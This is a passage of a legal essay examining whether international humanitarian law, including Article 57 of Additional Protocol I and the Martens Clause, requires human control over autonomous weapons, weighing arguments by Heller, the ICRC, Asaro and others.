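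Drafters do sometimes write down the obvious. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provides that every moving vehicle shall have a driver, and that drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times. The drafters were hardly thinking of automation, but the wording later became an obstacle to automated cars, and the parties amended the convention to accommodate them. Had Additional Protocol I contained a similar sentence about weapons, states would now be arguing about exceptions to the rule rather than about whether it exists. The omission is weak evidence of what the delegates wanted, because an assumption that everyone shares leaves no trace in the negotiations, whether people would have fought to keep it or given it up without regret.

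The way IHL regulates attacks also left little room for a rule on human control. As the ICRC says, the rules are technology-neutral, and they do not refer to autonomous weapons. They set out whom an attacker may target, how much incidental harm is too much and what care the attacker must take, but not whether the attacker should identify a tank with binoculars, by radar or from a satellite photograph. A text from 1977 can therefore still govern weapons developed since. This neutrality also means that an armed force gets no exemption for using a machine, and that no article expressly bars machines from particular tasks.

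The law on weapons, as distinct from the law on attacks, mostly bans specific kinds of weapons. These include biological and chemical weapons, blinding lasers, bullets that expand in the body and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. An autonomous weapon that spread nerve gas would be unlawful because of the gas. Two general prohibitions also apply to every weapon. It must not be of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and it must not be indiscriminate by nature.

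The rule against indiscriminate weapons brings something like control into the general law, because it requires that people be able to direct a weapon and limit its effects. The ICRC argues that a weapon fails this test if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, because using it would be like firing blind. It reaches the same conclusion about weapons that keep learning after activation, and probably about swarms whose collective behaviour emerges only in operation. This standard is demanding, but it concerns whether the user can foresee the weapon's effects, so a simple, predictable munition can meet it without anyone watching.

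Some people did see the problem coming. *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, 1987), a long explanation of the text, came out ten years after the conference. Most of its contributors had been in the ICRC's delegation. Its passage on Article 36, the rule on weapons review, describes remotely controlled weapons and weapons linked to sensors in the field. It says that these lead to an automated battlefield on which the soldier matters less and less, and that jamming makes the fighting still more indiscriminate. It ends with a warning that technology will destroy people who let it master them. The idea was not obscure by then, since the United States had dropped thousands of sensors along supply routes in Laos in the late 1960s to guide its bombers.

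This passage complicates both sides' arguments. It weakens the claim that automation was unthinkable when states wrote the Protocol, which makes the Protocol's silence on human control look a little more deliberate. But it also treats the loss of human mastery as a danger, and does so when discussing the article that obliges states to examine new weapons. The Library of Congress describes the *Commentary* as a scholarly work, and it appeared too late to count as part of the negotiations, so it is not a record of what governments agreed. It shows that well-placed lawyers had noticed automation by 1987, but not that any delegation proposed a rule on it and had it rejected.

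### The argument that a lawful result is enough

Lawyers who deny that IHL requires human control usually start from the principle that international law allows states to do what no rule forbids. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that courts cannot presume restrictions on a state's independence. The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to weapons in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear arms, observing that states make weapons unlawful by prohibiting them and that a weapon does not need prior authorisation. No treaty prohibits weapons for being autonomous, and anyone who claims that a customary rule does would have to prove that the rule exists.

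A common reply is that the right to choose means and methods of warfare "is not unlimited". Article 35 of Additional Protocol I states this rule, and the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls it a basic tenet of IHL. A state therefore may not use whatever it likes just because no specific ban exists. But the rule helps little with autonomous weapons, because it establishes only that limits exist, and anyone relying on it must still show that one of those limits is a requirement of human control.

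Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this approach to autonomous weapons. They argue that existing law would already prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons, such as those that nobody could aim, and that only certain uses of the others would be unlawful. On this view, how a target is selected does not matter in itself. If the radar hunter destroys an enemy radar in an empty valley, the attack is lawful because it hits a military objective and harms no civilians. Having an operator press a button just before the strike would not make it more lawful.

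*Autonomous control is human control*, the post on the ICRC's blog that traces control back to the software, makes a similar argument. Depending on the operation, an attacker may be able to meet the duties in attack by relying on an autonomous weapon, or may need a great deal of direct human involvement. On this view, any fixed minimum of involvement would be a separate requirement, which implies that the rules on attack do not already contain one.

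The United States has taken a related position in the GGE. It argues that distinction and proportionality impose duties on people, and that the law does not require a weapon to make legal judgements. It accepts that a person must be responsible for every attack and disputes only that the person has to choose or approve each target. A 2018 US working paper listed possible humanitarian benefits of autonomy, including munitions that deactivate themselves, better awareness of civilians in the area and more accurate strikes.

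The case against a control requirement therefore comes in two versions, which supporters do not always separate. According to the first, the law does not require any human judgement behind a strike that is otherwise lawful. According to the second, human judgement lies behind every strike, because people wrote the software and a commander released the weapon. Supporters of the second version accept that the law requires human judgement somewhere, so the remaining dispute is about how far in advance, and in how general terms, a person may make that judgement. Supporters of the first version need not accept this, but they have to show that the law regulates only results.

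### Machines compared with soldiers

The most ambitious defence of autonomous weapons claims that they will obey the law better than people do. Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, argues this at length in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He and Lena Trabucco had written about the same comparison in an earlier article. He complains that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and never gets angry. He argues that real soldiers suffer from biases, exhaustion and fear, and that combat makes all of these worse.

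Like the contributor to the ICRC's blog, Heller denies that a machine "decides" to kill, since people gave it its targeting rules. He also rejects the objections from dignity and moral agency, so for him the remaining question is whether autonomous weapons can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers. Many opponents accept that the answer matters. Heller quotes Robert Sparrow, a philosopher critical of autonomous weapons, who admits that the case for them would be strong if they killed fewer non-combatants than human troops.

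Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Heller argues that if a state could reduce civilian casualties by sending an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers, the article would oblige it to do so. The late Christof Heyns, a United Nations human rights expert who had serious objections to such weapons, had allowed in 2013 that there could be an obligation of this kind. But the ICRC notes that the rules on precautions may also require an attacker to choose a weapon that lets a human intervene over an autonomous one, if it would cause less civilian harm and using it is feasible. Under Article 57, the choice between people and machines depends on which would better spare civilians in the particular attack.

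On distinction, Heller mainly argues that the law gives more weight to what people do than to what they are thinking. An attacker who recognises an enemy soldier's uniform does not need to know the soldier's intentions. Heller treats this as object recognition, at which machines are getting better. He cites a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about the same as people achieve.

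The result is real but is weak evidence of how such a system would perform in war. A system with that accuracy puts roughly one photograph in nineteen into the wrong category, which is tolerable for a shop. The photographs showed products, not people who hide, run through smoke or dress to deceive a camera. Recognising a uniform is also not enough to establish that a soldier may lawfully be attacked, because a wounded soldier who can no longer fight wears the same uniform as before.

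Heller treats surrender in much the same way. A soldier becomes protected by clearly expressing an intention to surrender, and Heller quotes a list of the usual signs from Sandoz and colleagues. On land, soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, or stop firing and come out of a shelter with a white flag. Aircrew waggle the wings and, if they can, open the cockpit. A ship's crew ceases fire and lowers the flag. Heller concludes that a machine has to recognise only a limited number of behaviours, and he cites the philosopher Nathan Wood, who claims that existing systems can recognise raised hands.

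The list is less complete than this suggests. The quoted passage describes what soldiers do "in general", and the article protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. The ICRC says that states have never agreed on a single method of doing so. Belgium, Cameroon and France are among those that take a white flag as a sign of surrender, whereas Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States take it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier bending to put down a rifle may look like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may be unconscious or gesturing incoherently from pain. Recognising raised hands covers only the easiest case. The attacker has to interpret behaviour in context, though Heller is right that this does not require mind-reading.

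Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a form of perfidy, the crime of abusing an enemy's trust in the law's protection. Heller concedes that there is "no obvious way to compare" how well people and machines detect it. He thinks they would probably do about equally well, since perfidy would have died out if it did not work against people. But its survival shows only that people often fall for it, not how often a machine would. Heller also admits that civilians taking a direct part in hostilities are harder to recognise. In an example from the ICRC, someone who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, whereas someone who steals them for the enemy does not, and the two may behave identically.

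His best point is about fear. A soldier who hesitates in front of a possible enemy may die, and so has a strong reason to shoot when in doubt. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait for more information. This is an advantage over a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, but the operator of a remotely piloted drone is not in danger either, and can also wait. The advantage comes from keeping soldiers out of range, which does not require autonomy. In many attacks, an autonomous weapon should therefore be compared with a similar one controlled by a remote operator, though that operator may still be tired or biased.

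Critics and defenders also mean different things by "as well as a soldier". Heller says that most critics accept his standard and quotes Amoroso and Tamburrini in support, but their standard is "a competent and conscientious human soldier". Heller compares weapons with actual soldiers, including exhausted and vengeful ones. A weapon could be better than the average soldier in a bad army and still fall well short of a competent and conscientious one. A soldier who shoots a prisoner violates IHL however many others do the same, so widespread violations cannot lower the standard for a machine.

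A useful test would compare soldiers, remote operators and an autonomous weapon given the same information in the same situations. It would count both unlawful strikes and cases where they wrongly held fire, and it would include enemies trying to fool each of them. Heller's evidence on uniforms and surrender does not come from such a test, and the record of actual fighting does not provide the comparison either. He mentions Russian Lancet and Ukrainian Punisher drones as weapons with an autonomous mode, but notes that a human normally supervises them and that it is unclear whether either side has used them fully autonomously.

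Even a good test might overstate how well the machine would perform in war. The ICRC notes that enemies can hack or deceive an autonomous weapon, and that it may interact unpredictably with other systems, all of which happens less in peacetime trials. Errors may also cluster, which an average error rate would not show. If one soldier mistakes a tractor for a tank, the next may not, but a thousand copies of the same software can all make that mistake at the same time.

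Heller presents his conclusion as a forecast. He says that machines will "eventually" meet the standard, and he accepts that those of 2023 lacked common sense and an understanding of people's intentions. His test implies that an armed force should not use a weapon in a setting where it is worse than people at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. If the forecast comes true, the argument that machines inevitably break the law will fail, but the law might still require something of the attacker besides a good result.

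### Why results are not the whole of the law

International lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. A builder who promises a house must deliver one, whereas a doctor who treats a patient carefully has met their duty even if the patient dies. Many of the rules on attacks are obligations of conduct, including the duty to take feasible precautions and the ban on attacks expected to cause excessive harm.

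The simplest form of the argument from results therefore fails. An army that shells a town blindly breaks the law even if every shell happens to land on an ammunition depot. Likewise, if the radar hunter's commander had a scout drone available and did not use it to check the valley, the absence of civilians was luck and does not excuse the failure to check.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept all of this and still argue that the law requires attackers to take care but does not say they must do it manually. Attackers already rely on radar and satellites to verify targets, and they could rely on software in the same way if it worked better. The mines protocol partly supports this argument, since it lets a self-destruct mechanism replace a guarded fence. But the states wrote that substitution into the text for one kind of mine, after negotiating what the mechanism had to do.

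The ICRC objects to generalising from cases of that sort. In its view, neither a technical feature nor a commander's instructions before the attack can by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. Commanders must keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. They cannot use their choice of weapon to excuse a missing precaution. If the weapon acts too fast for anyone to stop it, the question is whether another weapon would have allowed someone to intervene and save civilians.

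That last point prevents an armed force from escaping the duty to cancel an unlawful attack by buying weapons that it cannot monitor. The duty arises when it "becomes apparent" that an attack is unlawful, and nothing will become apparent if nobody can see what the weapon is doing. But because Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon, the attacker has to justify using one without a camera or a radio link. The mines protocol also lists "the availability and feasibility of using alternatives" among the circumstances that determine which precautions are feasible.

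Even with this addition, the duty of care is not a general requirement of human control. Suppose a second commander of a radar hunter has no scout drone, uses every available report, confines the search to uninhabited desert and keeps it short. No other available weapon would endanger civilians less, and a radio link would be useless because the enemy is jamming all frequencies. This commander has taken every feasible precaution, although nobody will see the radar before the munition hits it. The first commander, who left the scout drone on the ground, has broken the law even if both munitions destroy a radar and harm no one.

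## The case that the rules on attack presuppose human control

An investigator can tell the careless commander from the careful one by what each knew when releasing the weapon and what each did with that information. The careless one would have to explain why the scout drone stayed on the ground. Many lawyers conclude from this that the rules on attack must presuppose that somebody judges the strike, because otherwise there would be no conduct to examine.

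The full argument has four steps:

1. The rules tell people what to do. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its first group of precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. These people have to make evaluations, such as whether civilian harm would be "excessive", and courts compare their answer with what a reasonable commander would have concluded.
3. States enforce the rules through people. A war crime needs someone with intent or knowledge, and an armed force needs a command that answers for its subordinates.
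4. Force that no person has judged therefore escapes the means by which IHL works, so the rules require a person to judge it.

The first three steps describe how IHL operates now, and there is plenty of evidence for them. The Protocol requires states to teach its rules to their soldiers, to make legal advisers available to commanders, and to have commanders prevent and punish breaches. Engineers can build a limit into a munition, but nobody can teach it the law or punish it for a breach. The fourth step is an inference and presents most of the difficulty.

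### Who "those who plan or decide" are

The ICRC points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so IHL takes effect only through what people decide and do on their behalf. It cites the phrase from Article 57 as an express statement of this in the treaty.

The phrase is weaker evidence than it seems, because it appears in only one part of the article. Elsewhere the drafters used the passive, writing that constant care "shall be taken" and that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it turns out to be unlawful. Sandoz and colleagues, in their commentary on the Protocol, apply the duty to cancel above all to the people carrying out the attack. A gunner who sees a school bus pull up beside the target must stop, even though a general planned the operation. But the article does not specify how the attacker must stop, so if a weapon detects the bus and turns away, its user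 can argue that this suspends the attack as required.

The delegates who negotiated the phrase were arguing about rank. According to the same commentary, some wanted to place these duties only on senior officers, while most wanted one rule that would also cover a junior officer in close combat. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it declared that the second paragraph of Article 57 bound only commanders of battalions or larger units, and it withdrew the declaration only in 2005. The delegates thus used the words "those who" to specify which people had these duties, not to choose people over machines.

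Both sides in the dispute over rank wanted the duty to fall on someone with enough information and authority to judge the attack. That supports a modest version of the first step. A private who loads a munition onto its launcher takes part in the attack but does not plan or decide upon it.

The common criticism that an autonomous weapon decides whom to kill does not help the critics' case under the part of Article 57 that binds those who decide upon an attack. If the munition made that decision, this part would bind nobody, because a munition has no legal duties. The ICRC avoids this problem by insisting that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human". That keeps a person under the duty, but it also concedes that whoever launches an autonomous weapon has decided upon an attack.

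### Judgements without a formula

*Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian Law* (Egeland 2016) argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions all call for "arguably unquantifiable decisions", so it is difficult to imagine an algorithm implementing them. It also argues that IHL "in many ways presupposes responsible human agency". The two claims need separate defences because a good enough program could refute the first, whereas the second concerns whose decision the law requires, which no test result could refute. Many arguments against autonomous weapons move from the first claim to the second without explaining the step.

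Proportionality offers the best support for the first claim. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. That test sets no numerical limit. Armed forces do use numbers to decide who must approve a strike. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, American planners needed the defence secretary's approval for a strike that they expected to kill more than thirty civilians. A strike expected to kill five people could still be excessive if it achieved almost nothing.

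Not every decision in an attack is of this kind, however. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras in 2025, because where a ball lands is a matter of fact, but it kept umpires, who decide, among other things, whether a player's outburst deserves a penalty. Identifying an object in the desert as a military radar is closer to a line call. But an attacker needs judgment to decide whether a bridge has become a military objective because the enemy intends to cross it, since the attacker has to infer those intentions from whatever clues there are. The ICRC says the legal definitions of combatants and military objectives call for "context-specific and values-based assessments", but it accepts that an object's contribution to the enemy's military action varies less if the object is military by nature.

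The ICRC's version of the presupposition argument reflects this difference. The ICRC argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement". It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks within an attack, but holds that people must still determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine performs its tasks well enough for the attack to comply. A commander may therefore rely on a sensor to recognise a radar, provided the commander has judged that sensor reliable enough in that location.

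In a 2016 book chapter, the international lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti base the need for human judgement on a duty to exercise discretion. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, note that the chapter draws on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. In many legal systems, an official with a discretionary power must use it in the case at hand, and may not hand it to someone else or decide every case in advance. A minister who refuses all applications unread has acted unlawfully even if every applicant deserved a refusal. Likewise, a commander who leaves the choice of targets to fixed criteria has decided cases that nobody has looked at. This objection applies even if the success rate is high, so the argument from discretion is more durable than one based on what software cannot do.

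Yet administrative law gives officials more freedom than the example of the minister suggests. In *British Oxygen*, decided in 1970, the House of Lords upheld a British ministry's policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The ministry could keep its policy as long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, a commander might adopt a policy of striking every military radar in a zone, as long as someone could still take account of a crowd in the street. A radar-hunting weapon would meet that condition while its camera and radio link worked, but not if the enemy jammed the link.

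The analogy also assumes that an armed force owes the people it may harm roughly what a government owes an applicant. This is plausible for civilians, whose safety the attacker must weigh, but much less so for enemy soldiers. IHL generally allows an attacker to kill them because they belong to the enemy's forces, without considering them as individuals.

### Someone to hold responsible

The third step relies mainly on criminal law. The 1998 Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A munition is not capable of intent or knowledge, but a commander who sends one into a crowded market, knowing what it will hit, is as guilty as if they had fired a rifle.

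Recklessness is harder to deal with. A commander might release the radar hunter near an airport even though tests have shown that it occasionally mistakes civilian radars for military ones. The *Galić* judgment treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute normally requires that the accused meant to bring about the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A court that followed *Galić* might therefore convict a commander whom the International Criminal Court would have to acquit. Command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, would not apply, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition cannot commit one.

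Lawyers call this a "responsibility gap", but human decisions can leave one too. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. People made every decision, and the United States disciplined 16 of them but brought no criminal charges, saying they had not known they were firing at a hospital. Human control does not guarantee that anyone will stand trial, but in this case the people involved could tell investigators what they had seen and believed.

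Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, examines the problem through a hypothetical case in which an army protects its base with a gun system that can engage people as well as missiles. The system treats people as threats if they carry a weapon, come within a set distance and ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base, carrying machetes to defend themselves. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander orders the system to fire, while in the other the system fires by itself.

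Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind breaches the principle of distinction. Some hold that attacking civilians breaches it whatever the attacker believed. Others argue that "directing" an attack at someone implies intent, which an honest mistake would rule out. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body the two states set up after their war.

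If the second reading is right, the presupposition argument is stronger. The sentries looked at these villagers and took them for fighters, and a court can ask whether that was reasonable. When the system fires by itself, nobody has considered the villagers, so nobody has made a mistake about them. The court can ask only whether the commander was right to trust the system in general. On the objective reading, the court could find a breach of distinction without knowing what anyone believed, and the argument would be somewhat weaker.

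A state can also be responsible where no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Pacholska argues that a state always remains responsible for the effects of an autonomous weapon, because a commander had to authorise its use in accordance with IHL. She defines "fully autonomous" systems as lethal machines that could rewrite their own rules of operation beyond any framework set for them. None exists, but if a state fielded one, she would treat it as the state's agent, much like an organ of the state, and attribute its conduct to the state directly.

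The GGE said in 2022, in a passage that Pacholska quotes, that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that may involve these weapons. So force that no human has judged does not escape the law altogether. Even if no one is convicted, victims may still have a claim against the state, although states often pay compensation without admitting that they broke the law.

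But a state is responsible only if the act was wrongful, and that often depends on what people did. A court cannot find an attack disproportionate, or the precautions inadequate, without establishing what the attacker could have expected and could feasibly have done. It can therefore hold a state responsible without finding a guilty person, but it must still examine somebody's decision, which may be only the decision to release the weapon.

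Marta Bo and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studied both kinds of responsibility in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). They conclude that working out how to ascribe responsibility in practice also helps clarify what IHL requires, permits and prohibits. To show that the radar hunter's commander fell below the legal standard, a prosecutor would need to know how reliable the sensor had to be and how long the search could last. Unless states answer such questions, responsibility will remain uncertain even if everyone agrees that some human must bear it.

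The requirement of a responsible command adds little to the case. Article 43 of the Protocol requires armed forces to be under a command responsible for its subordinates' conduct, and the GGE's 2019 guiding principles call for autonomous weapons to operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". But the principles are not binding, and a chain of command can exist even if no one in it has thought about a particular strike.

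### An assumption, a duty or a condition

Even if the rules on attack presuppose a person who judges, the consequences depend on what sort of presupposition this is.

The presupposition of human control may be only a factual assumption. The drafters pictured human attackers because they knew hardly any others. If such an assumption stops being true, nobody has broken the treaty. Lawyers apply the old rules to the new situation as well as they can, and states that dislike the result have to negotiate a new rule. Shany and Shereshevsky, who want human control, come close to conceding this about the text. Assuming for the sake of argument that a machine could respect distinction, proportionality and precautions without direct human oversight, they find it difficult to maintain that, without a specific agreement, existing IHL prohibits such a machine.

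The presupposition of human control could also be an implied duty. Interpreters sometimes read an unwritten duty into a treaty because the written ones could not function without it, but the International Court of Justice has limited this practice. The peace treaties that Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania signed after the Second World War provided for commissions to settle disputes. Each side was to appoint one member, and the United Nations Secretary-General could choose a third if the sides failed to agree on one. The three governments refused to appoint anyone. The Court advised in 1950 that they had a duty to appoint their members, but that the Secretary-General could not set up the commissions without those members, because a court's task is to interpret treaties, not revise them.

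Caution suggests reading into the law only as much human control over autonomous weapons as its written duties need. Someone must be able to verify the target, weigh the harm and, where feasible, call off the attack. An implied duty would therefore forbid armed forces from using a weapon in a way that leaves nobody able to do these things. It would not require a person to approve each strike, since a commander who knows enough about the weapon and the area can verify the target and weigh the harm beforehand.

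The most demanding possibility is that human judgement is constitutive of compliance with IHL, so nobody can comply without it. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, wrote in 2012 that "human judgement is constitutive of the system of justice", a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote. He argues that laws are always incomplete, so someone has to decide whether a rule fits the case at hand, and the people affected must be able to question that decision by appealing to another person's reason. In war, he argues, officers can pass their authority to subordinates, who are themselves responsible and whom the officers must oversee, but not to a weapon, because a weapon is not a responsible agent. If a machine became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers.

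On this view, Heller's comparison between soldiers and machines is irrelevant. However well a machine performs, it cannot comply with the law, just as two players who ignore the rules of chess cannot produce a real checkmate. The constitutive claim can only be that when no human has judged a strike, IHL still applies to it and the attacker has failed to comply. If the strike lay outside IHL, the civilians near it would lose the law's protection, which Asaro would strongly oppose. The Protocol's definition of an attack covers the strike because it does not specify who or what carries out the violence, and the ICRC holds that every strike by an autonomous weapon must comply with the rules on attack.

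Proportionality again provides the strongest support for this argument. Asaro argues that the value of human lives relative to a military objective is not fixed in advance, and that people partly settle it by making the judgement. If so, a machine has no correct answer to reproduce. It could at most predict the judgement commanders would make, as an opinion poll might predict a jury's verdict without deciding the case. This does not apply to an attack on a radar in an empty desert, because no civilians are at risk.

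The comparison with justice is weaker in other respects. A defendant can answer the charge and appeal, but an enemy soldier can do neither, even when a human is aiming the rifle. Shany and Shereshevsky object that it is unclear how a soldier's decision to attack differs morally from the decisions of those who programmed and deployed a weapon able to attack a legitimate target lawfully. Mines are also a problem for Asaro, as they are for any strict rule of human control. If the judgement involved in laying a minefield satisfies the constitutive condition, that condition requires very little.

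Shany and Shereshevsky base their case for human control on what they call the humanitarian "ethos" of IHL, which they find in the structure of its rules. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never orders them, so soldiers and their commanders always have a choice. A weapon that strikes everything that fits its target profile could replace this selective use of force with attacks on every lawful target. They conclude that even if such weapons met each specific norm, "the general ethos of IHL counsels against their use". They define human control as a person's ability to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging a target, so writing its software or deploying it does not count.

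Few lawyers would dispute that IHL permits attacks without requiring them. But someone with a permission may use it every time, and a commander who releases the radar hunter has chosen to use it against whatever radars turn up. Shany and Shereshevsky allow that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and they do not claim that the law's structure settles the matter. A constitutive condition could not be overridden in this way. They offer a weighty reason for requiring human control, and look to the principle of humanity and to human rights law to turn it into a legal rule.

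### Deciding by switching it on

The most serious objection to the presupposition argument is that the presupposition is true but requires almost nothing. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon has planned or decided upon an attack, but Article 57 does not specify how closely that person must have considered each object the weapon may strike. The commander of the radar hunter who reads the intelligence and orders the launch has made a decision, and so has a soldier who arms an anti-vehicle mine on a road. The military lawyer Eric Talbot Jensen calls the requirement of human judgement "erroneous" in the title of a 2020 article. Shany and Shereshevsky cite him for the view that IHL does not require direct human control over weapons, and for his record of how far states disagree about it.

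The reply is that Article 57 requires those who decide on an attack to verify the targets and weigh the expected harm. Someone who switches on a weapon without any idea of what it may hit has made a decision but has not met these requirements. The ICRC therefore holds that, before activating a weapon, users must assess every strike it could make over the whole area and period in which it is active, whoever or whatever may trigger the strike. It also holds that they may not declare a broad class of objects military in advance, except to some extent where the objects are military by nature. A commander may set the weapon to attack tanks, but not every lorry in a district just because the enemy sometimes moves troops by lorry.

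The ICRC says that users must "ensure" that all these strikes comply with the law. Taken literally, this is stricter than the Protocol, which requires feasible precautions and judges proportionality by what the attacker expected. An artillery officer, for example, does not have to guarantee where every shell will land. But the ICRC also limits the duty to relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes of circumstance. The reply succeeds with that limit, which brings the duty much closer to the treaty.

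A commander with poor information may not launch just because they have done what is feasible to verify the target, since the ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies in full. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. Commanders who cannot find out have to narrow the search, choose another weapon or hold off.

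Amoroso and Tamburrini use the arguments against autonomy to distinguish meaningful control from a mere formality, and the same method can establish how much control the rules on attack presuppose. If the law needs a person to verify and to weigh, that person must understand the target profile and the sensor's weaknesses, have recent information about the area, and have the authority to refuse. The attack must be limited enough in area and duration for that person's judgement to cover what actually happens. The duty of precaution may also require someone to watch the attack and be able to call it off, where this is feasible. A human officer who signs a release form without being able to answer questions about any of this does not satisfy Article 57.

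This is close to what Horowitz and Scharre propose, but it requires much less than Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want a human to choose each target by default. It rules out sending the radar hunter over a city based on an old map, but does not rule out sending it over uninhabited desert, even under jamming.

The argument matters most for weapons that target people. Nobody can assess at activation whether a soldier will be wounded or surrendering when the weapon strikes. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. This conclusion depends on what target profiles can capture, so major improvements in the technology could weaken it. The ICRC asks states to adopt a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, rather than relying on interpretation of existing law, and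 acknowledges that states disagree about which limits that law already imposes.

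## The case from humanity, dignity and the freedom to hold fire

Some lawyers think an existing rule applies while states disagree about a new treaty. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. If humanity or public conscience forbids leaving a killing to a machine, human control could be a legal duty even though no treaty article mentions it.

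### The Martens Clause

The clause came out of a dispute at the first Hague Peace Conference about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to be free to punish them, whereas Belgium and other small states, which were more likely to be invaded, wanted to protect resistance. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and professor of law, resolved the dispute with a declaration that the delegates put into the preamble of their convention on land warfare. The declaration stated that the principles of international law would still protect both inhabitants and combatants in cases the convention did not cover. The preamble also says that the parties did not mean to leave such cases to the arbitrary judgement of military commanders. Because the clause began as a limit on human discretion, it is a slightly odd basis for demanding more human discretion.

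In 1977 states put the clause in the main text of a treaty, as Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. Where neither the Protocol nor another treaty covers a case, international law still protects civilians and combatants through principles that come from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

Human Rights Watch says in its 2018 report *Heed the Call* that existing treaties do not cover autonomous weapons, because none deals with them specifically. A defender of the weapons can answer that the rules on attack cover every strike, and that the lack of a ban is not a gap in the law. The treaties do cover the strike, but they do not specify whether a person has to take part in it.

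Lawyers also disagree about what effect the clause has when it applies. In 2017 a philosopher writing on the ICRC's blog set out narrow, moderate and broad interpretations without choosing between them. In the narrow interpretation, the clause is a reminder that custom still binds states that have signed a treaty. That would not affect the radar hunter, because anyone who wanted to restrict the munition would still have to find a customary rule against it.

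On the moderate interpretation, the clause helps lawyers choose between possible meanings of existing rules. Staiano (2025) takes this approach in *Principles of Humanity*, using the clause to interpret the law on weapons in a way that protects human dignity. For example, a lawyer might argue that doubt about whether a commander could feasibly keep a radio link to the radar hunter should count in favour of keeping it. On the broad interpretation, which human rights organisations often prefer, the clause is itself a source of law, so humanity or public conscience could forbid a weapon that neither treaty nor custom forbids.

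The International Court of Justice could have settled the legal force of the Martens Clause in its 1996 advisory opinion, which the United Nations General Assembly had requested, on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Russia argued that the clause had become obsolete now that states had a fuller code. Britain argued that the clause could not make a weapon unlawful without a customary rule prohibiting it. The Court rejected the Russian view, counting the clause as customary law and calling it "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". But it relied on the clause only to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. It found no comprehensive ban on them in treaty or custom, and it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen dissented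 because he thought the clause itself gave legal force to humanity and public conscience, whose content could change with conditions.

This outcome counts against the broad interpretation. If the principles of humanity did not by themselves outlaw nuclear weapons, they are unlikely to outlaw a munition that destroys one radar. The comparison is imperfect, because several states had based their defence on nuclear deterrence for decades, and the Court took that practice into account. No such practice supports weapons that seek out and attack people without human control.

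### A duty in the abstract

The international lawyer Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan argues that the Martens Clause makes human control "in abstracto" a legal duty. On her view, the law requires human control in general, even if the clause does not settle what a crew must do with a particular weapon. This is more modest and more plausible than claiming that the clause bans autonomous weapons, since nobody could derive a maximum operating time or area from the word "humanity".

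Many legal duties are this abstract. Drivers must take reasonable care, and courts have worked out what that means over thousands of accidents. There is no such body of judgments on human control, so most of the dispute would continue under the clause. Horowitz and Scharre would still disagree with Amoroso and Tamburrini about the radar hunter, and the clause does not show which pair is right, or whether the duty falls on the state that buys the weapon, the commander who launches it, or both.

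Even under an abstract duty, a state could no longer argue that human control is legally irrelevant as long as the results are lawful. But a person activates every autonomous weapon now in use, so a state that counts activation as control would not have to change anything.

### Evidence of public conscience

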